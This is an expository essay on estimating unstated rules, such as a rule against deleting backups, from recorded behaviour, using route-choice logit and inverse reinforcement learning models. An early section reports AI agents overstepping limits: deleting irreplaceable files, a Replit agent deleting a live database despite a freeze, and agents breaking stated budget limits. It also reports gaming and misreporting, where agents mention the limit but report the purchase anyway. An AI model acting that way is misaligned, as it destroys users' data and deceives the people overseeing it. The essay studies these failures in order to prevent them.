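# Inferring unstated constraints for software agents from the routes people choose

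## What could observed routes reveal about rules nobody stated?

Route-choice models use the routes people take through a network to estimate what they try to avoid and how much trouble they will take to avoid it. If commuters regularly drive an extra kilometre to stay off a steep hill, that kilometre measures their dislike of the hill. This is called an *implicit cost* because nobody stated it and the analyst estimates it from what people gave up. Economists call such records *revealed preference* data because they contain people's actual choices rather than survey answers. Machine-learning researchers have built related methods that infer people's goals from recorded behaviour, and some of these also try to infer which actions a person treats as off limits. Inferring those limits is useful for software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, because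 the people who assign the tasks leave many of the rules unstated.

Suppose a user tells an assistant to free some space on a full disk that holds caches, old installers, videos and a large folder of backups. The user doesn't say that the backups must stay, because it seems too obvious to mention. The assistant has logs of several hundred occasions when people did the same job by hand, and nobody ever deleted a backup. Can the assistant conclude that a rule protects the backups?

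A rule of that sort is a *side constraint*, a limit on how someone may do a task, which holds even when breaking it would finish the task sooner. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested AI agents on requests with unspoken limits. One of their examples, "Delete old documents to free up space", is almost the same job. The request doesn't mention active projects or files that have no backup, so an agent that deletes the largest old files may destroy work nobody can replace. Of the 16 models they tested on 205 scenarios, the best, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of them. These results understate how well agents of early 2026 handled everyday requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it.

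Newer models are more careful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that on a set of workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, GPT-5.6 Sol took destructive actions at a rate of 2.9%, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, took none. The older model's rate also fell to zero when it had written instructions about when to stop and ask the user. But OpenAI still attributes most misbehaviour in coding work to overeagerness combined with a permissive reading of instructions, which treats anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. Its examples of conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to include deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

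An agent can know a rule and still break it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of agent failures, describes how a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database although its user had ordered a freeze on all changes. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen. When a budget limit appeared only on the screen, agents broke it in 92.6% to 100% of runs. When the user stated the limit, they still broke it in 61.0% of runs in one configuration and 38.5% in another, and in most of these violations the agent mentioned the limit in its closing message but reported the purchase anyway. Better inference would not have saved the Replit database, because the user had already stated the rule, but it might save the backups, where nobody has told the agent that there is a rule to follow.

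### Five reasons an action might never appear

Logs in which no backup is deleted have at least five possible explanations, and so do records of a driver who never uses a certain street.

| Why the action never appears | Nobody deletes a backup | A driver never uses the street |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids it | Company policy protects backups | Only residents may drive there |
| It is costly | Making new backups would take an evening | The street has a toll |
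| Something better was always at hand | Emptying the caches freed enough space every time | A parallel road has always been quicker |
| The person did not know of it or could not do it | The folder is hidden, or needs an administrator's password | The street is missing from the driver's map, or the van is too tall for its bridge |
| It happened and the record missed it | The log covers typed commands but not deletions by mouse | The GPS signal drops out between tall buildings |

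All five explanations produce the same records until conditions change. If the caches are already empty, people who chose them only for convenience will turn to the backups. People who dread the evening's work will hold out longer, but give in when the alternative is worse than a lost evening. Someone who had never noticed the folder may delete it on discovering it, and someone who lacked the password will leave it alone only until they get the password. If the log had a gap, people were deleting backups all along. People obeying a rule will leave the backups alone even if they know of the folder, can delete it and have run out of easier options. An agent that mistakes one of the other four explanations for a rule will annoy the user by refusing work it should have done. The reverse mistake deserves more weight because it can destroy the user's only copy of something.

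Routes through a city are no easier to interpret. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of methods for modelling travel from records, describes a parent who has to drop a child at school before a deadline and then get to work, in a city that has just introduced a toll. The parent bypasses a tolled link. That could reflect sensitivity to the price, the school deadline, lack of access to a vehicle, incomplete information, a gap in the GPS trace, or congestion caused by other drivers. A model that can attach any value to any street can fit the records well under any of these six explanations, so a good fit doesn't show which one is correct. The school deadline is awkward even for someone looking for rules, because it is a rule that shapes the route, but it sets when the child must arrive and doesn't ban the tolled road.

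Tran and colleagues try to separate such explanations by assigning each to a part of the model. They distinguish the environment (what can happen at all), the objective (what the traveller wants), the choice mechanism (how wants turn into choices, with some randomness) and the observation process (what ends up in the record). A password on the backup folder belongs to the environment, the dreaded evening to the objective, and the missed mouse click to the observation process. These distinctions are useful for classifying an explanation once somebody knows it is true, but the analyst may not be able to work out which one is true from the logs alone.

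### A software task drawn as a network

To apply route-choice methods to the disk, we need to draw the job as a map. A road network consists of junctions, or nodes, joined by *links*, and a *route* is a sequence of links from a start to a destination. Zimmermann and Frejinger (2020), in *A tutorial on recursive models for analyzing and predicting path choice behavior*, use a toy road network with four nodes and four routes from node 1 to node 4, of lengths 2, 3, 4 and 6. The same network can represent the disk job if node 1 is the full disk, node 4 is a disk with enough free space, and the lengths are minutes of work.

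| Route | Length | As a way of freeing disk space |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4, by the short link | 2 | Delete the backups |
| 1–2–4 | 3 | Empty the caches (1), then uninstall unused programs (2) |
| 1–2–3–4 | 4 | Empty the caches (1), delete old installers (1.5), compress old logs (1.5) |
| 1–4, by the long link | 6 | Move the videos to another drive |

Node 2 is then the disk with its caches emptied, and node 3 is the disk with its installers removed as well. A *demonstration* is a recorded sequence of actions by someone doing the task, such as emptying the caches and then uninstalling some programs.

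The general form of such a drawing is a *Markov decision process*, which describes a task as states, the actions possible in each state, where each action leads, and the reward or penalty it brings. In the road network, the nodes are the states and the links are the actions. Taking a link always leads to the same next node, but the general definition also allows for chance, so an attempt to uninstall a program might sometimes fail. "Markov" means that the current state must contain everything that matters for what comes next. If a state lists only the amount of free space, a disk whose backups also exist on a second drive looks the same as a disk holding the last copy, and a rule against deleting the last copy cannot be written down.

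*Utility* is the number a model gives an option for how attractive it is, and *cost* is utility with the sign reversed. If length is all that matters, deleting the backups has a cost of 2 and a utility of −2, the highest of the four routes. The *choice set* consists of the options a model treats as available to the person choosing. An analyst who believes that everyone could delete the backups will include all four routes, while one who knows that the folder has a password will include only three.

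Suppose the logs contain many demonstrations of the routes that take 3, 4 and 6 minutes, but none of the 2-minute route. The gap is suspicious because the missing route is the quickest. If people had never moved their videos to another drive, the six minutes it takes would be enough to explain why, without a hidden rule. Constraint inference methods use much the same reasoning to estimate which states or actions are forbidden, given behaviour assumed to respect the prohibition. The reasoning is sensible, but the quickest route could also be missing because of the password, or because the two minutes don't include the evening spent making new backups.

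The rule about backups appears nowhere in the drawing. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter built their test the same way. Each scenario lists a few objects, such as an app or a settings page, with their current states and the actions available on them. In the file-deletion case they describe, the simulated device carries out a delete command whether or not the file has a backup. The requirement to check first exists only in the scoring sheet, which the agent never sees. Most real disks also delete a backup folder as readily as a cache. An agent could explore every state and action without finding the rule, which is why records of what people do with the same options are worth examining.

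### What people will do, what they care about, what they may not do

Someone with a pile of demonstrations might want to learn three different things from them.

Observed routes could reveal what people will do next. Imitation learning aims to predict this by training a program to reproduce recorded behaviour. A program trained on the disk logs would leave the backups alone because everyone in the logs did, without having to infer why. This works while new jobs resemble the old ones, but once the caches are empty and the videos are gone, the logs contain no example to copy.

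Observed routes could also reveal what people care about. Route-choice models try to estimate this. One of them, the recursive logit, treats a route as a series of link choices, each of which takes into account what lies ahead. Inverse reinforcement learning also tries to estimate it, by inferring the reward someone pursues from their actions. Unlike imitation, such an estimate can be applied to a network nobody has travelled yet. But it is also less certain because, as Tran and colleagues point out, a model can match observed paths without recovering preferences. Zimmermann and Frejinger note that there may be infinitely many ways to assign costs that make the observed routes the best ones. For example, if every link is assigned a cost of zero, every route is as good as any other.

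The remaining target is what people may not do. Tran and colleagues argue that a legal prohibition is not necessarily a large negative preference, and the four routes show how treating it as one can fail. Suppose we add a penalty of 10 to deleting the backups, which raises the cost of that route from 2 to 12. The agent will then choose one of the alternatives, which cost 3, 4 and 6. But if those three are used up and the only other option is to buy and install a new drive at a cost of 60, deleting the backups has the lowest cost again. A penalty of 1,000 would fail the same way if the only alternative cost even more. For known physical and legal rules, Tran and colleagues therefore recommend removing the action from the set of available actions, so that the agent can't choose it however large the saving.

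However, a prohibition can work like a price for some drivers. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) separates physical constraints, which an agent cannot violate, from norms, which it can violate at the risk of a sanction, and from values, which rank outcomes. A car cannot drive through a wall, but it can drive down a street reserved for residents, and a driver in a hurry may decide that the fine is worth paying. A model that deletes the street from the choice set will be wrong about where that driver goes. The right treatment depends on what the model is for. A traffic forecast has to account for how often people break the rule, whereas an agent that is able to delete the backups needs a limit that holds however large the savings get.

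So far, researchers have had more success predicting people's choices than determining whether people avoid something because they dislike it or because it is prohibited. In the transport studies that Tran and colleagues reviewed, with a search running to August 2026, the evidence on separating preferences from constraints was thin. Can records of the routes people choose, through streets or through software, ever distinguish an unstated rule from other reasons for avoiding an action? If the records aren't enough by themselves, what else would an agent need before it could safely treat an action nobody takes as forbidden?

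## How does a route-choice model turn observed routes into costs?

Drivers travelling between the same two places take different routes, and many don't take the shortest. A model in which everyone minimises one fixed cost cannot explain this. In the four-route network, a single trip along the 3-minute route would contradict the idea that people care only about length. Most route-choice models therefore include a random term and estimate each route's probability.

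### Random utility and the logit formula

Econometricians write the utility of a route r as

U(r) = v(r) + μ ε(r)

The first part, v(r), is the sum of the route's recorded attributes, such as length or the number of left turns, each multiplied by a coefficient for how much people mind it. The second part, ε(r), covers everything that mattered to this person on this occasion but that the analyst didn't record. For example, the driver may have had a letter to post on the way, or the computer user may have wanted the videos on the other drive anyway. The person knows both parts and takes the route with the highest total, but the analyst knows only v(r) and so can calculate only the probability that each route has that total. The scale, μ, sets the size of the random part, ε(r).

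The probabilities depend on how the random terms vary. Suppose they are independent across routes and all follow an extreme value type I distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probabilities then take a simple form, the *logit*, which machine-learning researchers know as the softmax:

P(r) = exp(v(r)/μ) / Σ exp(v(s)/μ)

The sum runs over every route s in the choice set, including r. In the four-route network, let v be minus the length and μ be 1.

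| Route | Length | exp(−length) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4, short link (delete the backups) | 2 | 0.1353 | 0.6572 |
| 1–2–4 (caches, then programs) | 3 | 0.0498 | 0.2418 |
| 1–2–3–4 (caches, installers, logs) | 4 | 0.0183 | 0.0889 |
| 1–4, long link (move the videos) | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0120 |

Each extra minute divides a route's probability by e, or about 2.72. If only time mattered, about two in three people would delete the backups to free up disk space. If nobody in the logs does this, the model must include a cost besides time to fit the logs.

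### Why only ratios of coefficients carry meaning

Utility has no natural unit. In the logit formula, v is always divided by the scale μ, so doubling μ and every coefficient leaves the probabilities unchanged. A coefficient of −1 per minute and a scale of 2 give the four routes probabilities of 0.474, 0.287, 0.174 and 0.064, and so do a coefficient of −0.5 per minute and a scale of 1. Observed routes therefore can't show whether people care a lot about time but have many unrecorded reasons for their choices, or care half as much and have fewer such reasons.

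Analysts usually fix μ at 1 and estimate the coefficients. A single coefficient then means nothing by itself, but the ratio of two coefficients can be interpreted because μ cancels out. For example, if the coefficient is −3 for a steep hill and −1.5 for a kilometre of road, the hill deters travellers as much as two kilometres of road.

### A route as a series of link choices

The logit formula needs a sum over all routes, and nobody can list all the routes through a city. Older models use a generated list of plausible routes, and their estimates can depend on which routes are listed. *A link based network route choice model with unrestricted choice set* (Fosgerau, Frejinger and Karlstrom, 2013) removed the need for a list with a model called the recursive logit. In this model, a traveller at each junction chooses the next link based on the sum of the link's utility and the value of being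 at its far end.

That value, V(k), is the utility a traveller at point k can expect from the best way on to the destination, before finding out what the random terms will be. It is zero at the destination. Everywhere else, with extreme value random terms, it is a "log-sum" over the outgoing links a:

V(k) = μ ln Σ exp((v(a) + V(a))/μ)

Here v(a) is the utility of link a and V(a) is the value at its far end. The probability of taking link a from k is

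P(a from k) = exp((v(a) + V(a) − V(k))/μ)

The full model defines the traveller's position as the link just travelled, so that a turn from one link into the next can have its own cost. For the four-route network, it is enough to use junctions as positions.

We can calculate the values backwards from node 4, where V is 0. The only route from node 3 to node 4 has length 1.5, so V(3) = −1.5. Node 2 has two routes to node 4, one of length 2 and one of length 3 (1.5 to node 3 and 1.5 from there), so V(2) = ln(exp(−2) + exp(−3)) = −1.6867. V(2) is higher than −2, the utility of the shorter route, because a person at node 2 can still pick whichever route turns out to suit them. At node 1, V(1) = ln(exp(−2) + exp(−6) + exp(−1 − 1.6867)) = −1.5803.

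From node 1, a person goes to node 2 with probability exp(−2.6867 + 1.5803) = 0.3307. From node 2, they go straight to node 4 with probability 0.7311 and to node 3 with probability 0.2689. Multiplying the link probabilities along each route gives 0.3307 × 0.7311 = 0.2418 for the 3-minute route and 0.3307 × 0.2689 = 0.0889 for the 4-minute route, as in the table. The two direct links again have probabilities of 0.6572 and 0.0120.

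The figures agree for any network in which the values exist. When we multiply link probabilities along a route, the value of each intermediate junction appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, leaving exp((v(route) − V(origin))/μ). The term exp(V(origin)/μ) is the denominator of the logit formula, a sum over all routes that the recursion computes without listing them.

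The model can even add up infinitely many routes. Zimmermann and Frejinger add a link from node 3 back to node 1, so a traveller could circle for ever. The values can no longer be found by working backwards, but exp(V/μ) satisfies a set of linear equations that a computer solves quickly. The probability of the shortest route falls to 0.6374, and routes with a loop have a combined probability of about 3%. The equations have a sensible solution only if link costs are high enough to make endless circling unattractive.

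### Finding the coefficients

So far the coefficient on length has been given. To estimate it from records, the analyst finds the value that makes the recorded trips most probable. The probability of all the trips together, the *likelihood*, is the product of their separate probabilities. The search uses two nested loops. The outer loop sets the coefficients, the inner loop solves for V at every point in the network and returns the likelihood, and the outer loop then adjusts the coefficients. Economists call this the nested fixed point algorithm.

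Suppose a thousand people's routes through the four-route network have an average length of 2.468. With a coefficient of −0.5, the model predicts an average of 2.89, which is too long. With −2 it predicts 2.15, which is too short. With −1 it predicts 2.468, and the likelihood is highest at this value. When utility is a weighted sum of attributes, the best-fitting coefficients always make the predicted average of every attribute equal the observed average. For a city, the averages for travel time, left turns, steep stretches and any other attributes in the model must all match at once.

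### Reading a detour as a cost

To measure an implicit cost, the analyst gives the feature its own coefficient. The coefficient on length stays at −1, and deleting the backups carries an unknown extra cost, in minutes. If people delete the backups as often as they take the 3-minute route, the extra cost is 1, because it cancels a one-minute advantage. If they delete the backups once for every hundred times they take the 3-minute route, the extra cost is 1 + ln 100, or about 5.6 minutes.

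If they never delete them, this method has no finite estimate, because every increase in the extra cost makes the logs slightly more probable. But the gains in probability soon become tiny. With an extra cost of 10 minutes, the chance of seeing no deletion in 300 jobs is already 97%, so it is hard to tell a 10-minute cost from an absolute ban using 300 such logs. This kind of model can measure a cost well only if some people sometimes choose a route that incurs it.

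City streets usually meet that condition. In *A nested recursive logit model for route choice analysis*, Mai, Fosgerau and Frejinger (2015) used GPS records of 1,832 car trips in Borlänge, Sweden, with more than 37,000 link choices on a network of 3,077 nodes and 7,459 links. In the plain recursive logit, the coefficients were −2.494 for travel time, −0.933 for a left turn, −4.459 for a U-turn and −0.411 for each link, which penalises routes with many crossings. A U-turn therefore deterred these drivers as much as 4.8 left turns, and a left turn as much as 0.37 units of travel time. A more elaborate version of the model changed the scale of the coefficients, so the travel-time coefficient shrank by a quarter, to −1.854, but a left turn was still equivalent to 0.37 units of travel time.

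Zimmermann, Mai and Frejinger (2017), in *Bike route choice modeling using GPS data without choice sets of paths*, studied 648 bike trips that 103 people in Eugene, Oregon, recorded with a phone app, on a network of 16,352 nodes and 42,384 links. Slope was hard to include because a route's utility has to be the sum of its links' utilities, but its average slope isn't the sum of its links' slopes. They solved this by letting the coefficient on distance vary with each feature, so that a thousand feet of steep street counts differently from a thousand feet of flat street.

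| Feature of the street | Change to the length coefficient of −2.25 | Plain street that costs as much as one mile |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs more than 4% on average | −3.24 | 2.44 miles |
| Heavy traffic | −1.01 | 1.45 miles |
| Medium traffic | −0.81 | 1.36 miles |
| Bike boulevard | +0.74 | 0.67 miles |
| Bike lane | +0.92 | 0.59 miles |
| Path away from the road | +1.80 | 0.20 miles |

A left turn through heavy traffic at a crossroads without a signal had a coefficient of −1.84. Compared with other turns at a crossroads, it deterred riders as much as an extra 820 feet (about 250 metres) of riding.

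Some of these figures are less reliable than others. Zimmermann and colleagues found a surprisingly high value for off-road paths and suspected that the cause was their small sample, in which many trips used such paths. The slope estimate has a standard error of 0.55, four times that of the length coefficient. The riders were volunteers, most of them frequent cyclists, and the model gives them all the same coefficients, whereas "mixed" models let tastes vary from person to person. The model also can't distinguish riders who dislike climbing from riders whose heavy cargo bikes can't get up the hill.

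### When routes overlap

The logit formula assumes that the random terms of different routes are independent, which is wrong when the routes share links. For example, a junction might offer three equally long routes to a destination, one on the left and two on the right that follow the same road until just before the end. The logit formula gives each route a probability of one third, so it predicts that two thirds of drivers will go right. Almost anyone would expect half to go each way, because the two routes on the right are nearly the same.

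Fosgerau and colleagues proposed a correction called *link size*. The analyst first uses rough coefficients to predict how much of the traffic between an origin and a destination would use each link, then adds that predicted flow to the utility as another attribute. Its coefficient was −0.227 in the Borlänge data, so links that many plausible routes share lose some utility.

The nested recursive logit of Mai and colleagues changes the random terms themselves, by letting μ differ from link to link. In the four-route network, both routes through node 2 begin by emptying the caches, so they share whatever unrecorded appeal that step has, and random variation between them should be smaller. Halving μ at node 2 changes the four probabilities to 0.709, 0.245, 0.033 and 0.013. The 4-minute route's probability falls most, from 0.089 to 0.033. An analyst who applied the plain formula to these choices,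 and kept the coefficient at −1 per minute, would wrongly conclude that deleting installers and compressing logs has a hidden cost of one minute, when the overlap alone explains the lower probability.

Overlap also affects predictions about what people do when a route becomes unavailable. In the plain logit, removing one route raises the probabilities of all the others by the same percentage. Mai and colleagues show the difference with two groups of three routes each. When they removed the most popular route, the probabilities of the other two in its group each rose by 151%, while those of routes in the other group rose by 93%.

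To test the corrections on real trips, they estimated each version on a random 80% of the Borlänge trips and tested it on the rest, repeating this 40 times. The average loss per trip, where lower is better, was 3.392 for the plain recursive logit, 3.336 with varying scales, 3.252 with link size and 3.204 with both. The typical probability given to the exact route a driver took rose from 3.4% in the plain model to 4.1% with both corrections. The choice of correction also affects the estimated costs. Adding link size to the plain model reduced the cost of a U-turn from 1.79 to 1.48 units of travel time. Models with varying scales are slow to estimate because the equations for V are no longer linear. For the Eugene cyclists, Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 15 days to estimate the nested model and one hour for the plain one.

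### The same formula from machine learning

Computer scientists reached the recursive logit independently. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues looked for a way to infer rewards from demonstrations when many different rewards could explain them. We can work through their method on the four-route network.

Suppose we know only that the demonstrations average 2.468 minutes. Many sets of probabilities have that average. For example, 88.3% of people might take the 2-minute route and 11.7% the 6-minute route, but this would assume without evidence that nobody uses the other two. The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that still match the known averages. Entropy, −Σ p ln p, measures the spread. The two-route split has an entropy of 0.36. The probabilities 0.6572, 0.2418, 0.0889 and 0.0120 give 0.89, the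 highest entropy possible with that average.

These are the logit probabilities. Maximising entropy with the averages held fixed always gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ·f), where f lists the route's attributes and θ holds one weight for each. This is the logit formula with θ in place of the coefficients divided by μ. Maximum likelihood also finds the weights that make the averages match, as with the average length above.

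Tran and colleagues give the conditions under which the two models coincide. Each action must lead to a known next state, rewards must add up along the route without discounting, the trip must end at a destination that everyone reaches, and the scale must be the same everywhere. A road map with fixed travel times nearly meets these conditions. But if an attempt to uninstall a program can fail, the probability of a sequence depends partly on chance, and the simple exponential formula no longer applies. Researchers then use maximum causal entropy, a version in which each choice can depend only on what has happened so far.

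Ziebart and colleagues also approximated the values that Fosgerau and colleagues calculate exactly from linear equations. A more important difference is how the models interpret randomness in people's choices. In the economists' model, the 1.2% of people who spend six minutes moving their videos had a good reason that the analyst didn't record. In maximum entropy, the randomness represents only what the analyst doesn't know, though some researchers attribute it to people making mistakes. All three interpretations fit the same records but lead to different predictions. For example, clearer on-screen instructions would remove mistakes but wouldn't change the choices of people who had a good reason.

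Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) described the first large application in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*. They trained a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by over 25 taxi drivers and used it to predict the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a trip still under way.

### From one city to the world's roads

Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to a road network with about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million routes from people using Google Maps navigation and tested on trips from other dates in the same two weeks. Training ran across many machines and used as much computing as a single graphics processor would do in 1.4 years. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the driver's whole route.

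The baseline was the fastest route with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. It matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide, and the learned model matched 49.6%. For mopeds and scooters in nine metropolitan areas, the match rate rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. The paper's headline gains of 15.9% and 24.1% are relative to the baseline, and equal 6.8 and 10.8 percentage points.

Barnes and colleagues combined two ways of planning. Their method treats the first ten steps away from the observed route as random choices, as in maximum entropy, and assumes the best route from there on. It trained 70% faster than full maximum entropy and was slightly more accurate. They suggest that people may plan in a similar way, weighing the nearby options and approximating the rest.

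Most of the gain over a simple model came from giving every link in the network its own adjustable cost. For car trips in the nine areas, a maximum-entropy model with a linear reward matched 45.2% of routes. Replacing the linear reward with a neural network raised this to 45.4%, while link-by-link costs raised it to 49.2% and the two combined to 50.1%. A separate cost for each link can absorb whatever makes people use or avoid it, including errors in the map. In Nottingham, the map marked a road as private because it had a gate, but the gate is never closed. Drivers went through, and the model learned to offset the penalty. The routes showed that the prohibition didn't exist, but the cost learned for that link contains no information about gates or private property and can't be applied to another street. The version with only link-by-link costs was also better than the linear one at picking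 the single most likely route, but it gave that route far too high a probability. Its average loss on test trips was 26.7, against 4.4 for the linear model, which is a serious fault if the aim is to measure costs from how often people take each route.

Neural networks helped more in a study with richer inputs. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (Zhao and Liang, 2022) used 24,470 taxi trips from six days in Shanghai, on a road network of 712 links. It excluded trips of fewer than 15 links because about 80% of those followed the shortest path. In its method, one neural network generates routes while another learns to tell them from real ones, and the reward can depend on the destination and its distance. In five-fold cross-validation, the method predicted held-out routes significantly better than the recursive logit and a logit over five generated routes.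 It also beat both on destinations absent from the training data, even when trained on only 100 trips. Training on 10,000 trips took about six hours, compared with four minutes for the recursive logit.

Zhao and Liang then let the model learn something about each of the 50 drivers with the most trips. On held-out trips, the share of a predicted route that needed changing to match a real one fell from 24.5% to 22.3%. This small gain suggests that the drivers' habits or tastes differed.

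A neural reward has no single coefficient for each input, so one can't be divided by another. Zhao and Liang instead estimated how much each input contributes to the reward, and found that the drivers preferred main roads and disliked turns, left turns more than right ones. Those contributions describe the fitted network, and Tran and colleagues warn against treating raw neural rewards as economic utilities. It is harder to tell whether the contributions would stay the same if the streets changed. Zhao and Liang closed one link in their model and found that the predicted taxis took plausible routes around it, but they had no records of what real drivers did when that street was closed.

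## Can a model tell a rejected option from one that was never considered?

The models described so far assume that people weigh every route in the choice set. Suppose that in a new batch of logs, 10% of people free disk space by deleting the backups, and the rest divide among the other three routes in the proportions that the routes' lengths predict. If everyone weighed all four routes, they must dislike deleting the backups about as much as 2.8 extra minutes of work. But perhaps nobody minds deleting backups, and only 15% of people know the folder exists. About two thirds of that 15% would delete it, which also makes 10%. Both explanations predict the same share for every route, so we can't tell them apart by collecting more logs under the same conditions.

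The options a person weighs form their *consideration set*. Deleting the backups could be missing from that set because the person didn't know about the folder, didn't have the password or knew of a rule against it. Learning that people didn't consider deleting the backups would rule out the explanation that they weighed it and found the drawbacks too great, but it wouldn't establish that there is a rule.

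### Adding up the possible consideration sets

Manski (1977), in *The structure of random utility models*, divided a choice into two stages. A person first arrives at a consideration set C and then chooses from it. Since the analyst sees only the final choice, the probability of route r is a sum over all the sets that contain it:

P(r) = Σ P(r given C) × P(C)

If 15% of people consider all four routes and 85% consider only the three that keep the backups, the probability that a person deletes the backups is 0.15 × 0.657 + 0.85 × 0, or about 0.10.

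The sum soon becomes impossible to compute, because four routes can form 15 sets, 15 routes can form 32,767, and 100 routes can form more than 10^30. Zimmermann and Frejinger explain that most models that rely on a generated list of routes therefore skip the sum and use a single set for each trip. A computer finds this set by solving variants of the shortest-path problem. The lecture slides *Importance sampling of alternatives for route choice models* list several ways to do this. Link elimination removes a link from the shortest route and searches again. Simulation draws random link costs and keeps the shortest route that results.

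Frejinger, Bierlaire and Ben-Akiva (2009), in *Sampling of alternatives for route choice modeling*, proposed treating the generated routes as a sample. They assumed that travellers weigh every possible route, which they admitted was questionable as a description of behaviour, and corrected for the fact that a generator finds some routes more readily than others. With the scale μ set to 1, the corrected formula is

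P(r given C) = exp(v(r) + ln q(C given r)) / Σ exp(v(s) + ln q(C given s))

The sum runs over the routes s in the sample C, and q(C given r) is the probability that the generator produces C when the traveller took r.

For example, suppose a generator sometimes pairs an observed route with one alternative. It adds the 6-minute route to 5% of the jobs in which someone took the 3-minute route, and the 3-minute route to 50% of the jobs in which someone took the 6-minute route. If people care only about time, they take the 3-minute route in about 242 of 1,000 jobs and the 6-minute route in about 12, so the generator makes about 12 pairs from the first group and 6 from the second. In these pairs, the 3-minute route looks only twice as popular as the 6-minute route, when it is really 20 times as popular. The terms ln 0.05 and ln 0.5 in the formula correct for this. In tests on synthetic data, Frejinger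 and colleagues found that models with the correction did much better than models without it.

The correction fixes the estimated costs but not the predictions. An analyst with the right costs must still choose which routes to include in the prediction, and Zimmermann and Frejinger knew of no consistent way to do that from a sample.

### An experiment with fifteen routes

To test how much a wrong choice set distorts estimates, Zimmermann and Frejinger simulated trips on a small network with 15 routes between one origin and one destination. The true coefficient on travel time was −2.00, and each link carried an extra penalty of 0.01. They estimated the coefficients with choice sets of different sizes, adding each traveller's chosen route if the set lacked it. In a second simulation, travellers ignored the three worst routes.

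| Routes in the analyst's choice set | Time coefficient when travellers weigh all 15 | Time coefficient when travellers ignore the worst three |
|---|---|---|
| Best 5 | 3.35 | 3.00 |
| Best 8 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Best 12 | −2.06 | −1.94 |
| All 15 | −2.15 | −2.04 |
| Recursive logit, which needs no list | −2.15 | −2.04 |

With the two smallest sets, the estimation failed to converge and stopped at positive values, as if travellers enjoyed long trips, because of the omitted routes. With the set of five, for instance, the sixth to twelfth routes entered the choice set only on trips where somebody took them, so in the analyst's data travellers took these slower routes every time they were available. The routes that were always in the set did little to offset this because their travel times were similar.

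The recursive logit gives every route some probability, so its choice set was too large in the second simulation. The model still estimated −2.04, with a standard error of 0.15. Zimmermann and Frejinger concluded that including irrelevant routes did no harm in this case, but that omitting relevant ones could do a lot of harm.

But the three extra routes were so bad that considering them would hardly have changed what travellers chose. Their utilities were −7.3, −7.3 and −7.4, against −2.3 for the best route. Travellers who weighed all 15 routes would have taken one of these three on about one trip in 300.

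Including an attractive route that nobody considers in the choice set can distort the estimates. Suppose people care only about time, with a coefficient of −1 per minute, but nobody considers deleting the backups. The average job then takes 3.36 minutes. If an analyst includes all four routes, with time as the only attribute, the fitted model has to match that average, which gives a coefficient of −0.19. The model makes people look almost indifferent to time and predicts that a third of them will delete the backups, although nobody did. A separate coefficient for deleting the backups would solve the problem here, because it could make deletion as unattractive as necessary to fit the choices, but this doesn't work when some people consider an option and others don't.

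Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2020) simulated that harder case in *A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity*. A thousand simulated people each made ten choices from up to five options, and the true coefficient was 2. For 10% of them, the option they would have liked best was unavailable, but the analyst assumed they could have chosen it. The estimate was 0.35 too low when the missing option was slightly better than the next best, and 0.74 too low when it was much better. The error remained even though the estimated model had a separate constant for every option. This result is more relevant to unstated rules than the one with 15 routes, because a rule is only noticeable when it forbids something people would otherwise do.

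### Models with cut-offs

Some models specify how people discard options before choosing. Castro and colleagues (2013) used thresholds on attributes, so that an option is discarded if, for example, it takes too long. The bounded choice model of Watling and colleagues (2018) gives a route a probability of exactly zero if it is worse than a set limit, which an ordinary logit never does. *A perturbed utility route choice model* (2021) points out two drawbacks of the bounded model: the analyst has to fix the limit in advance and list the routes to apply it. Its alternative can also leave routes unused, but doesn't need the list.

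We can estimate a rough cut-off for the disk job from the logs. If anyone spent six minutes moving videos when they could have finished in two, their cut-off is at least four extra minutes. If nobody did so in 300 jobs, but some people took the 4-minute route, a cut-off between two and four extra minutes is plausible, because the ordinary logit gives such a log a probability of only 2.6%. A stronger dislike of long jobs could also explain the missing six-minute jobs, but it would make the 4-minute route rarer too, whereas a cut-off would leave the proportions among the three shorter routes unchanged. The analyst needs options on both sides of a cut-off to estimate it.

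Deleting the backups is the shortest route, so no limit on length can exclude it. The limit would have to apply to something else, such as how long the job would take to undo. If deleting the backups is the only option that is hard to undo, we can't tell from the logs where that limit lies, or even whether people care how hard a job is to undo. In *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, Guevara (2026) criticises attempts to imitate people's screening rules as ad hoc and impossible to verify.

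### Detecting inattention from lopsided responses

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?*, found a way to estimate consideration without observing it or knowing in advance which attributes affect it. They use a property of models in which everyone weighs everything. If c(r) is the cost of option r, then for any two options

change in P(r) per unit of c(s) = change in P(s) per unit of c(r)

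In the four-route network, a small increase in the time it takes to uninstall the programs raises the share of people who delete the backups at a rate of 15.9 percentage points per minute. A small increase in the time it takes to delete the backups raises the share who empty the caches and uninstall programs at the same rate. This symmetry holds for many models besides the logit, including models in which tastes vary from person to person, provided that people value an extra minute equally on every route.

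Now suppose half the people empty the caches and uninstall programs out of habit, without considering any other route, and the other half weigh all four routes. Suppose also that more people start comparing routes as the habitual one gets slower, at a rate of 20 percentage points per minute. Slowing the habitual route then raises the share who delete backups by 21.1 points per minute, because some people who were already comparing routes switch and others start comparing. Slowing the deletion of backups raises the habitual route's share by only 7.9 points per minute, because people acting from habit don't notice the change.

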